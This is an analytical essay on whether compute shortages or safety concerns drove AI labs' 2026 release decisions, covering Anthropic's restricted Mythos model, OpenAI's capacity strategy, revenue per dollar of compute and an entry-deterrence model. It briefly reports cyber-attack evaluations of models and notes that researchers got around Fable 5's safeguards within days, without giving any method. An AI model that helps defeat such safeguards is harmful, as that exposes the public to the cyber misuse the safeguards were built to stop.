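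The most likely explanation is that Anthropic settled for less precise safeguards. In the first post, it said it wanted them to be both strong and precise. In the second, it admitted that they blocked many harmless requests and said it had accepted this to release Fable "as soon as we could". A lab can therefore release a model safely sooner by accepting more false alarms, and it has commercial reasons to do so. Fortune (2026) points out that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares.

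Anthropic also says it doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before the launch. That month began just after it signed the SpaceX deal on May 6. If a lack of safeguards had been the only thing delaying a very profitable product, Anthropic could have moved those people in April. The dates fit two explanations. Anthropic may have seen less reason to hurry before it knew when it would have the chips, or it may have needed a few weeks to learn from its partners what the safeguards had to stop.

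The timing of the public release can't show whether safety or compute had held the model back, because both constraints were easing at the same time. By June Anthropic had better safeguards, and the chips it was renting from SpaceX were due. The new model was also probably cheaper to run. If compute per token fell by the same 60% as the price, the same chips could serve two and a half times as many tokens.

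### What happened to the two limits after June

Events since June are more informative, because Anthropic relaxed one limit and kept the other. In July, Pro subscribers had to buy credits to use Fable 5. By November, Pro plans included its successor, Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the price had fallen to $8 and $40. A capacity limit should ease in this way as a lab gets more chips and more efficient models.

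Anthropic continued to restrict access to Mythos, releasing Mythos 5.1 in September only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It did the same with Mythos 5.2, which has the same price and underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Tokens from the two should cost Anthropic about the same to produce, so a shortage of chips can't explain why it sells Fable to everyone but Mythos only to organizations that pass a check.

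The cyber restrictions also cover much cheaper models. Security teams now have to apply for advanced cyber features on Sonnet 5.5, which costs a quarter as much as Fable 5.2 and is otherwise open to free users. If the restrictions were meant to save compute, Anthropic would have little reason to extend them to one of its cheaper models.

Fable's classifiers don't save much compute either. Opus 4.8 cost half as much per token as Fable 5. If compute were proportional to price, and Opus answered every request in 5% of sessions, Anthropic would save about 2.5% of Fable's compute, before subtracting what the classifiers use.

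This evidence is limited, because Anthropic now gives up little revenue by keeping Mythos closed. It can sell nearly all of the model's abilities through Fable. In April it withheld the whole model, which meant giving up much more revenue if it had the chips to serve it, but hardly any if it didn't.

Mowshowitz argues that AI companies hardly ever exaggerate dangers for publicity, and that Anthropic would have got far more attention by releasing Mythos. The second point is persuasive only if Anthropic could have served the model widely. A lab that couldn't would lose little by keeping it closed, and would also look responsible. His better argument is that outsiders could check the claims. AISI's test didn't depend on Anthropic's word, and partners could see for themselves which flaws the model found.

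The US government opposed the expansion in April, and Anthropic needed its approval on June 26 before it could restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. The continued restriction is therefore not entirely Anthropic's decision and may partly reflect the government's judgement, though the main concern is still security.

### OpenAI had more compute and released GPT-5.5

OpenAI had about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. It released GPT-5.5 widely on April 23, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. AISI later found that GPT-5.5 completed the same 32-step attack in some attempts.

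Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that could carry out the same dangerous task, and OpenAI, which had more chips, released its model to the public. This is the best evidence for the compute explanation. It also shows that the risk didn't force every lab to choose a closed release, though Anthropic could still have been sincere about safety.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Mythos Preview's result comes from only ten attempts. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the two models may differ a good deal. The test also measures whether a model can carry out a long attack on a simulated network, while Anthropic's main worry was a different skill, finding unknown flaws in widely used software. Finally, AISI published its result after OpenAI had made its decision.

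What an ordinary customer can get a model to do also depends on its safeguards, which a test of the model's capabilities doesn't measure. By June OpenAI had a scheme much like Anthropic's, with unrestricted cyber features only for vetted researchers, government partners and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. If OpenAI already had good enough safeguards in April and Anthropic didn't, safety work explains the difference between the two companies at least as well as compute does.

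Comparing only two labs can't separate the effects of compute, safeguards and attitude to risk. The release of GPT-5.5 makes it more likely that compute played a part in Anthropic's decision, but it doesn't make it more likely that compute was the main reason.

### OpenAI restricted Astra anyway

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying subscribers and developers in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It kept the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of vetted users. Since OpenAI offered the restricted version to all those customers, it clearly had the chips to serve the model.

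OpenAI has a lot of compute, yet it restricts the cyber features of Astra, a model it sells widely. Anthropic had divided Fable and Mythos in much the same way three months earlier. Because OpenAI is less short of compute than Anthropic, its restriction makes it easier to believe that Anthropic keeps Mythos closed for safety.

OpenAI's restriction of Astra in September is weaker evidence about April, when Anthropic withheld a whole model and not just its cyber features. The politics had also changed by September, because the US government had suspended Fable 5 in June and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI may have restricted Astra partly to avoid similar treatment. No lab had had a model suspended in this way when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April.

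### Telling a safety limit from a capacity limit

Fable 5 was subject to both a safety limit and a compute limit within a few weeks. From June 12 to June 30, a government order meant that no customer could get it at any price. The government lifted the order after Anthropic changed a filter, which required no new chips. In July, subscribers who reached their usage cap could buy credits to keep using the model.

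The most useful test is whether customers can pay to get around a limit on access. If they can, the lab is managing capacity or profit, since a dangerous request is just as dangerous from someone who pays more. If they can't, the reason still may not be safety, because a lab may turn away money to keep chips for research. An outsider can then look at how much compute the excluded person would need, since a shortage can't explain turning away someone who needs very little.

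What a limit covers also helps show the reason for it. A safety limit should depend on what is requested and who is asking, and it should also apply to small models with the same dangerous skill. A capacity limit should depend on how much the model is used and the model's cost, and it may vary with the time of day, as Anthropic's subscriber limits did in March.

A lab can still present a shortage of computing power as a safety limit. If 500 organizations pass its security check but it has chips for only 200, it can approve 200 and tell the others that vetting takes time. From outside, this looks the same as a careful safety process, and the lab might even be short of vetting staff as well. Project Glasswing could have worked like this, although the programme's small size makes it unlikely.

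Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing how much compute Mythos Preview needed per token compared with Opus 4.6, how much of its fleet it could have moved to serving in April, how many organizations asked for access, and how many it refused or delayed, with the reason in each case. The first two figures would help competitors, so Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold them, but an outside auditor could check them in private.

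The best evidence would be a record of the decision from before April 7. If Anthropic had written down which tests its safeguards had to pass, and separately how many chips a wide launch would need, an auditor could check when it met each condition. If the chips were ready in April and the safeguards weren't, safety caused the delay. If the safeguards passed in May and Anthropic waited for SpaceX's chips, a lack of compute caused it. If both were missing in April, getting only one would not have allowed a wide release, and the condition met last would be the one Anthropic was waiting for in the end.

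## Does the lab with the most compute win?

The week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI told investors that its larger supply of compute gave it a lasting advantage. Quartz reports that OpenAI also referred them to an analysis by Ben Thompson, who had suggested that a shortage of chips might explain Anthropic's closed release.

Eight months later, OpenAI's claim looks too strong. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026 while apparently spending less on compute, and in the spring three other companies with huge numbers of chips were well behind both. A lab probably needs a very large fleet of chips to compete at all, but among the labs that have one, fleet size has been a poor guide to which has the best models or earns the most.

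### OpenAI's two memos

The investor memo had the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to taekim. OpenAI argued that compute was "now a product constraint", so a lab without enough of it would struggle both to improve its products and to serve its customers. The argument describes a loop:

1. More and newer chips let a lab train better models and produce each token more cheaply.
2. Ample serving capacity keeps the products running, and lets the lab offer generous limits and free access.
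3. Better, cheaper and more reliable products bring in users and revenue.
4. The revenue pays for more chips.

If two labs spend all their revenue on chips, the larger lab's lead widens only if revenue rises more than in proportion to compute. Suppose one lab has 1.5 times its rival's compute. If revenue is proportional to compute, the lead is still 1.5 times a year later. If revenue rises with the square root of compute, the lead shrinks to 1.22 times after one year and 1.11 times after two.

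A few days later, a memo to OpenAI's staff leaked. In it, Denise Dresser, the company's new revenue chief, wrote that Anthropic's "strategic misstep to not acquire enough compute is showing up in the product", as quoted in The Indian Panorama's *AI market is ours*. She also accused Anthropic of building its story on fear and restriction.

Dresser gave considerable weight to things other than compute. She conceded that Anthropic's focus on Claude Code had given it an early edge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new Spud model will make all its products*, she thought the main bottleneck in selling AI to businesses was whether they could use it on a large scale. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reports that she also complained that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had held the company back, and called demand through its new partnership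 with Amazon "frankly staggering". If she was right about those problems, extra chips would not have solved them.

One memo was meant to keep investors paying for OpenAI's expensive building plan, and in the other Dresser was encouraging a sales team that had been losing business customers. Quartz reported that Anthropic's share of US companies' AI spending had climbed to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%.

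### How much of the loop has evidence behind it?

There is good evidence that more compute improves service. A chip shortage at least partly caused Claude's outages and busy-hour limits in spring 2026, and OpenAI had enough compute to raise its usage limits when Anthropic tightened its own.

It's much less clear that poor service costs a lab revenue, at least quickly. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, to $11.6 billion, although that quarter included some of its worst months for reliability. Customers put up with the outages because they wanted the product. Anthropic might have earned more with more chips, and some customers switched to competitors or tried them alongside Anthropic. OpenAI said in April that 3 million people a week were using Codex, its coding agent, up from 2 million less than a month before.

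OpenAI has so far bought chips mostly with investors' money rather than revenue. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $10.9 billion from operations on revenue of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Investors have covered the difference, including through a $122 billion fundraise. OpenAI's growth in compute therefore depends on investors' confidence as well as on its customers.

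Anthropic is a better example of revenue paying for compute. It had raised about $141 billion by October and still had about $131 billion, as Mowshowitz points out, so customers had covered most of what it spent. It turned to investors to pay for its future contracts, which are far larger. Its share sale on November 18 raised $81.3 billion, and six technology companies put in another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

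### Can a lab with customers buy the chips it lacks?

OpenAI's argument did not persuade Thompson, even though OpenAI had cited him. In Stratechery he bet that "owning demand will ultimately trump owning supply". Signing up one more user and delivering an AI product to them over the internet costs almost nothing, so the lab with the most attractive product should gain the most users, and their money will pay for chips that now belong to someone else. His example was Anthropic's deal for Google's TPUs, which takes supply away from a competitor.

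Events soon supported him. Within about a month Anthropic had rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX, and half of its third-quarter compute bill went on short-term capacity. The extra cost helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. But Rijo notes that the loss also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges Anthropic would still have made a profit, so it could afford the extra cost of buying late.

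The plan also depended on a willing seller. SpaceX had a large working data centre to spare because its own models were doing badly. If its chatbot, Grok, had been as popular as Claude, Anthropic might have found nothing comparable at a reasonable price.

Late buyers may also find less computing power to rent in future. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, though they call the comparison difficult and their analysis informal. Demand can't outgrow supply like that for long without higher prices, which would put some customers off. If these estimates are even roughly right, a lab that relies on renting at the last minute will pay more each year, and OpenAI's early contracts will become more valuable.

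Thompson saw a weakness in his own argument. If more compute makes a product better, supply might decide who wins the demand. That depends on how closely the quality of a lab's models follows the size of its computing fleet, and in 2026 the two were only loosely related.

### The competition in 2026

By August, Anthropic's latest reported annualized revenue had passed OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

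Anthropic's revenue includes what customers pay for Claude through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This difference doesn't seem large enough to change which company has more revenue. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic spent about 19% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on partner fees and marketing. Subtracting the same share from its third-quarter revenue leaves $13.7 billion, still well above OpenAI's total.

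Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in that quarter, while OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50%. Price cuts and the crackdown on distillation explain only part of Anthropic's slowdown. Growth would still have been only about 63% after adding back the $600 million lost to lower prices and discounts and removing distillation, at its highest estimated share of 7%, from second-quarter revenue.

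A shortage of chips also doesn't convincingly explain the slowdown, because growth slowed just as Anthropic was adding a lot of capacity. Mowshowitz blames the models, writing that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable's data-retention rules caused problems, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that summer is a slow season. Bloomberg credits OpenAI's recovery to competitive models, aggressive price cuts and better agents, in an article The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

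Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again, and in October it did. Its annualized revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. It grew by at most 9% in August and September combined, then by 14% in October. The recovery came soon after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which fits his explanation, but one month is limited evidence and the July figure came from press reports.

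OpenAI's recovery seems to have stalled. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Lower prices may be hiding growth in use. Even so, if OpenAI had been short of chips, extra capacity should have raised its revenue, so its main problem in the autumn was probably finding customers who would pay enough.

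Anthropic could still run into financial trouble. It has now committed to spend about $900.9 billion, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup that. The article raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearly saturated. If so, Anthropic will have made the opposite mistake from the one Dresser described.

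OpenAI's case is strongest among consumers. A lab without a very large amount of computing power could not serve ChatGPT's users, many of whom pay nothing. These users bring in less money than Anthropic's business customers, but that may change. OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it said the ads were on course to bring in $1 billion a year.

### Google, xAI and Meta

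Google owns more AI chips than any other company, yet it was weak in coding agents in early 2026. In May, Second Thoughts cited an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding. Even some engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch from Claude to its own tools. Coding was the most profitable part of the AI market at the time. However, it is only one use of AI, and Google DeepMind gets only part of Google's chips.

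Google also profits from its chips by renting many of them to Anthropic under a long contract. At the November offering price, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion. A company with a lot of compute can make a lot of money from the AI boom without having the most popular model.

By mid-2026 SpaceXAI had more compute than Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic six months earlier, but SpaceX decided that selling capacity to Anthropic was worth more than using it. Second Thoughts considers SpaceXAI's models so unimportant that the company couldn't make use of Colossus 1. SpaceX may simply have expected to earn more from the sale. Anthropic's payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which it expects to do in December 2026, and few labs could earn that much from a model that lagged behind its competitors.

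At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab had about 84% as much compute as Anthropic, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, in April, and Thompson judged it "in the game" but not state of the art. Second Thoughts blames Meta's long record of disappointing models on dysfunction and changes of leadership.

These judgements date from April and May, and any of the three companies could have improved since. Still, they show that a lab can have about as much compute as Anthropic and be far behind it. No company with little compute has led the field, however. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and Second Thoughts counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much.

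### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and about $1.70 in the third. OpenAI doesn't publish this ratio, but reported totals give a rough comparison:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Compute spending, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $7.3 billion |
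| Revenue per dollar of compute, 2025 | $0.80 | $0.63 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute spending, third quarter of 2026 | About $12.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute, third quarter of 2026 | About $0.80 | $1.72 |

The $12.5 billion is one-fourth of the $50 billion that Greg Brockman said OpenAI would spend in 2026, so actual spending in a single quarter could be quite different. Still, the table suggests that Anthropic's advantage is recent, because in 2025 it earned less per dollar of compute than OpenAI did.

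Part of the improvement came from the shortage. Anthropic had ordered most of its compute long before demand jumped in early 2026, so its revenue rose while its compute bill hardly changed, which raised the ratio. A lab that turns away its least profitable customers will also have a higher ratio than one that serves everybody, but it may earn less in total.

The ratio of revenue to compute spending is measured in dollars, not chips, so a change in rental prices can look like a change in efficiency. At the second quarter's ratio, Anthropic would have spent about $8.2 billion on compute to earn its third-quarter revenue. It actually spent $1.7 billion more. If short-term compute cost about 50% more than the same capacity under a long contract, that alone would explain the difference. Anthropic says the short-term purchases reduced the ratio, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks,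 revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

Timing also distorts the ratio. Anthropic paid for much of its current models' training in earlier quarters, when its bills were smaller, and the research it paid for in the third quarter will mostly earn money later. The ratio therefore understates how much money a fast-growing lab's research compute will eventually bring in. If the next models disappoint, however, the ratio will have overstated that amount.

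The ratio also leaves out every cost except compute. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, according to Nolan, so about $7.7 billion went on staff, partner fees and everything else. But the ratio includes research compute, which gross margin leaves out. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) calculates that counting half of research and development as a cost of sales would cut Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 from about 85% to about 55.5%.

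### When a smaller fleet has more effective compute

A lab with fewer chips can also catch up by using them better. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, explained these efficiency gains, called compute multipliers, to investors with an example transcribed in Willison (2026), *359 posts tagged “anthropic”*. If a lab needs 100 units of compute to train a model, a 4x multiplier lets it train the same model on 25 units, or use all 100 to train a better model that would once have needed 400.

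Multipliers combine by multiplication, so a 2x improvement in the training method and a 1.5x improvement in the data make 3x together. A smaller fleet has more effective compute than a larger one when:

smaller lab's multiplier ÷ larger lab's multiplier > larger fleet ÷ smaller fleet

Epoch AI's median estimates put OpenAI's computing fleet at about 1.5 times the size of Anthropic's in December 2025. If Anthropic's methods were more than 1.5 times as efficient as OpenAI's, Anthropic had more effective compute. If both labs had made their methods four times as efficient, OpenAI's lead would still be about 1.5 times.

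The required advantage changes with how each lab divides its chips. Applying the research shares of their 2025 compute spending (about half at OpenAI, 60% at Anthropic) to the two fleets gives:

| Use | OpenAI (million H100e) | Anthropic (million H100e) | Efficiency advantage Anthropic needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | 1.74 | 1.19 | 1.5x |
| Research and training | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.2x |
| Serving | 0.87 | 0.48 | 1.8x |

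Shares of spending are only a rough guide to shares of chips. But the result fits what customers saw in early 2026, when Anthropic's models were at least as good as OpenAI's but its service was much worse. Anthropic could make up for a small deficit in computing power for research with slightly better methods. Its deficit in serving was far larger, and a better training method doesn't increase the number of requests its chips can handle.

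Brown said that Anthropic's multipliers were hard for others to copy, but he did not say how large they were. But ideas spread between labs through research papers and staff who change jobs. Suppose Anthropic had found a 2x multiplier in December 2025 and OpenAI had matched it six months later. With both fleets unchanged, Anthropic would have led in effective compute by 2.38 million to 1.74 million for those six months, then fallen behind by 2.38 million to 3.48 million. To stay ahead, the smaller lab has to keep finding improvements before the larger one does, and testing ideas also takes compute.

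Brown expects Claude to help with this, and eventually to find multipliers by itself. In his most concrete example, Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days, a job that used to take dozens of engineers several months. This is Anthropic's own account, but if it's accurate, Anthropic can now use almost any AI chip it can rent. That would make Thompson's strategy of buying supply as needed much easier.

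### How long a lead lasts

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was only a few months ahead of Anthropic in computing power. OpenAI's total, measured in H100 equivalents, had grown about fourfold a year since 2023. At that rate, OpenAI had reached Anthropic's December level in September.

Leads in model quality have been about as short. Second Thoughts describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic was ahead in the areas that mattered. By May many considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September OpenAI released Astra, and in November Willison reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models on a range of tests. OpenAI probably had more compute than Anthropic for most of this time but didn't stay ahead.

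Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. Epoch AI reported in June that, since January, the best of them had trailed the best closed models by about four months. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

Four months may slightly understate how far the open models lag. The same 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In Epoch AI's September figures, GPT-5 scores 150 and Astra, released 13 months later, scores 167. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes about six months.

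Dangerous skills can spread just as fast. In September, Anthropic's security researchers gave several models 100 tasks that involved breaking into software. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took full control of the target program in 4% of its attempts, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic has an interest in warning about Chinese competitors, and the difference between 4% and 6% may be chance. But less than six months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, an open-weight model could do some of what had worried the company.

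A lead of a few months is still worth a lot of money when most of a lab's revenue comes from models less than six months old. The lead might last longer if competitors couldn't distil the leader's models, since distillation lets them benefit from compute that the leader paid for. A lab could prevent most distillation by selling only to customers it trusts, but it would then lose much of the revenue it needs to buy more chips.

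## Does more compute make a lab release sooner and more widely?

More compute probably helps a lab release a model more widely, because serving each extra user takes chips. There is much less evidence that it makes a lab release sooner. Competition and the need to cover costs push labs to launch quickly whether they have many chips or few, and a lab that is short of chips may feel more of this pressure.

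### Spare capacity removes a brake

A lab without enough chips has to release a model to a small group of users first, even if it isn't worried about safety. The limited release gives the lab time to find faults that its own tests missed. A lab with plenty of chips can skip it.

It takes many conversations to find a rare fault. Suppose a new model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. The chance of this happening at least once is about 10% in 10,000 conversations and 95% in 300,000. A lab that releases the model to a small group first and watches closely will probably notice the fault after a few cases. But if 1.2 billion people each have one conversation with the model in its first week, about 12,000 of them will get the dangerous advice.

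OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 in ChatGPT shows how quickly a lab with a lot of computing power can widen access. Paying subscribers got the model on October 7, 2026, and free users were due to get it the next day, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 with visuals, interactive features and faster responses*. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had some experience with GPT-6 by then, since paying customers had been using the first models for a month. But Clubic's *GPT‑6 pour tous* reports that within ChatGPT, those customers could use it only in the tools for work and programming. OpenAI could learn little from a month of office work and coding about how the model treats a teenager who asks for advice. OpenAI's safety report showed that GPT-6 did worse than before on some tests involving teenagers, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6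 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). OpenAI also reported improvements, such as better resistance to attempts to get around the safeguards over several messages.

Still, a chip shortage is a poor substitute for a safety policy. It gives access first to the customers who pay most, who aren't necessarily the best at finding faults, and it lasts only until the lab gets more chips. OpenAI planned to release GPT-4.5 to its $20 subscribers only a week after its $200 subscribers. Anthropic was short of chips when it put Fable 5 on general sale, and within three days researchers had found a way around the safeguards and the government had ordered restrictions.

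A lab can also choose to wait before releasing a trained model. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and OpenAI tested and improved it until its release in March 2023.

Safety rules can hold a model back even when a lab has enough chips. Under the *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability for severe harm until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the stronger safeguards that Astra needed because it could attack software. Competition can weaken these rules, though. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025).

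The framework covers severe harms, so it does little to prevent everyday ones, such as bad advice to a teenager. A slow rollout may be one of the few things that limits those everyday harms, and a lab with spare chips will roll out slowly only if it chooses to.

### Compute that is already paid for

A lab that has promised to pay for chips needs revenue to cover the bill. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, it would total $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion the company is due to pay for the 12 months after September 2026.

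Anthropic also has to pay for staff, partner fees and everything else. Excluding non-cash charges for employees' donations, these costs came to about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, or $23 billion a year. Anthropic would therefore need about $93 billion in revenue over the 12 months to break even, before any further short-term rentals. From an annual rate of $71 billion at the end of September, revenue would have to grow by a little over 4% a month. It grew by 14% in October, so breaking even looks achievable, but only if customers keep buying more.

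Most of Anthropic's customers haven't promised to keep buying from it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is 15% of what Anthropic owes in the next year. Anthropic is trying to move companies to contracts with a fixed minimum in return for lower prices. Until more of them agree, it has to keep offering models that they prefer to its competitors'.

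But Anthropic owes the $69.8 billion whether or not it launches a new model, so the debt alone isn't a reason to launch one early. What matters is how much the lab loses by waiting:

cost of a month's delay = revenue from the launch − value of the same chips in other work

Delaying a release costs a lab more if it has paid for its compute in advance, but only a little more if it has good research to run on the chips. Suppose a new model would bring in $3 billion a month and need $1 billion of compute. A lab that rents by the month saves the $1 billion by waiting, so a month's delay costs it $2 billion. If the lab has already paid for the chips and would leave them idle, the delay costs the full $3 billion. If it can use them for research worth $0.8 billion, the delay costs $2.2 billion.

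The growth in OpenAI's use of its own coding agents suggests that a delayed launch wouldn't leave many chips idle, because labs seem to have research that could use them. *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, measures this use among the company's researchers. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up 62% from September. That equals what 120 subscribers on the $20 plan pay in a month. The heaviest tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. These list prices overstate what the usage costs OpenAI.

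A lab in debt can also rush to release a model if it fears running out of money. Anthropic has enough cash to delay a model by several months. A run of disappointing models would be much more dangerous than a delay, because debt payments continue for years and investors might not provide more money.

### Buying capacity to scare off rivals

A company can also buy capacity to discourage competitors. The economist Michael Spence (1977) argued that an established firm might keep more capacity than it needs so that it can threaten to increase output if a rival enters its market. Avinash Dixit (1980) pointed out that the threat works only if the firm would want to increase output once the rival had entered. Buying the capacity in advance can make it want to, because producing more then costs less.

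Suppose an AI lab leads its market and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival does, the leader can share the market or flood it with free access, high usage limits and low prices. Flooding the market earns the leader 6 before it pays for the extra chips it needs. Those chips cost 2 if it buys them in advance and 4 if it has to buy them in a hurry. The table gives the leader's profit first, then the rival's:

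| What happens | Leader waits to buy chips | Leader buys extra chips in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 10, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Rival enters, leader shares the market | 5, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Rival enters, leader floods the market | 2, −2 | 4, −2 |

If the rival enters before the leader has bought the extra chips, the leader will share the market, because sharing earns it 5 and flooding the market earns it 2. The rival expects this, so it enters and makes 3. Once the leader has the chips, flooding earns it 4 and sharing earns it 3, so it would flood the market if the rival entered. The rival would lose 2, so it stays out. The leader then earns 8 instead of 5, even though it never uses the extra chips.

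Some of OpenAI's behaviour looks like that of a lab using extra compute to widen access. It told investors how much more capacity it expected to have than Anthropic, and in a memo that taekim obtained, it said the extra compute would let it be "more generous with builders". It raised usage limits while Anthropic was tightening its own, and cut prices sharply in July.

But AI chips are easier to repurpose than a factory built for one product. If the leader in the example could rent out its extra chips for 2, sharing the market would earn it 3 + 2 = 5. That is more than it would earn by flooding the market, so the rival could safely enter. The threat to flood the market fails if the extra chips are worth more than 1 elsewhere, which is half of what they cost. Being able to use the chips for research would weaken the threat in the same way.

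SpaceX rented much of its computing capacity to Anthropic instead of using it to compete. A lab's threat to compete is stronger when its chips are hard to rent out. Fewer companies can use TPUs than Nvidia chips, so Anthropic's leased TPUs may commit it to competing more than Nvidia chips would.

The model fits the AI market poorly for other reasons. OpenAI's main competitors are already in the market, and several have parent companies that can pay for years of losses. Flooding the market also takes idle chips, which were scarce in 2026. If OpenAI meant to discourage Anthropic from competing, it failed, because Anthropic responded by buying far more compute.

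No public evidence shows that OpenAI bought chips for this purpose. It may have expected many customers and then competed for them, which would explain the generous limits and lower prices just as well.

### Free users and business customers

Compute might affect what kind of product a lab releases as well as how many people get it. OpenAI told investors that its compute lets it offer its tools to "hundreds of millions of people". In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman admits that buying so much compute on relatively little revenue looks "weird", and attributes it to his belief that everyone should share in the benefits of AI. Anthropic has less compute and earns most of its money from businesses that pay based on usage.

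Even OpenAI doesn't give everyone its best model. Free users of GPT-6 get Luna, and most paying subscribers get Sol. Developers pay $2 per million input tokens for Sol and 10 cents for Luna. Clubic reports that Sol scores about a dozen points higher than Luna on OpenAI's internal test of web research. With a fixed number of chips, a lab that wants to serve a billion people has a strong reason to work on small, cheap models, while a lab that sells to companies has more reason to build an expensive agent that can work for hours.

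These choices lead to different risks. A small model used by a billion people can do a little harm to many of them, including children. An agent with access to a company's files and systems reaches fewer people but can do more damage in each case.

Compute may not be the cause of the difference, though. ChatGPT was already very popular when OpenAI signed most of its large compute contracts, so OpenAI probably signed them at least partly because it had the users. Anthropic's customers also came at least partly before its compute. It became popular with programmers, who need a lot of computation and will pay for it.

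One exception came in late September, when Willison thought Anthropic had the better free model, although OpenAI probably still had more compute. OpenAI moved its free users to GPT-6 Luna soon afterwards. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* adds that Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a small model, on the day the GPT-6 rollout began, and claimed that it beat Luna on several tests. Competition for free users seems to have affected both labs, regardless of how much compute each had.

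### A lab short of chips may be in more of a hurry

A shortage of compute could make a lab release sooner to raise money for more chips. If customers want more than the lab can serve, each extra chip is worth a lot to it. A lab that can already serve everyone gains less from another chip, so it has less reason to rush a launch to pay for one.

Anthropic's filing gives some support for this. Kahn quotes its statement that the company must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. In June, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic accepted safeguards that blocked many harmless requests so that it could sell Fable 5 sooner.

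A lab with no spare chips can still make more money by launching a new model, if the model earns more from the chips the lab already uses. The model can be good enough to sell at a high price to a few customers, as Fable 5 was, or it can need less compute for the same work. For example, if Sonnet 5.5 uses 30% fewer tokens than Sonnet 5 for the same task, and each token takes as much compute as before, the same chips can do 43% more work.

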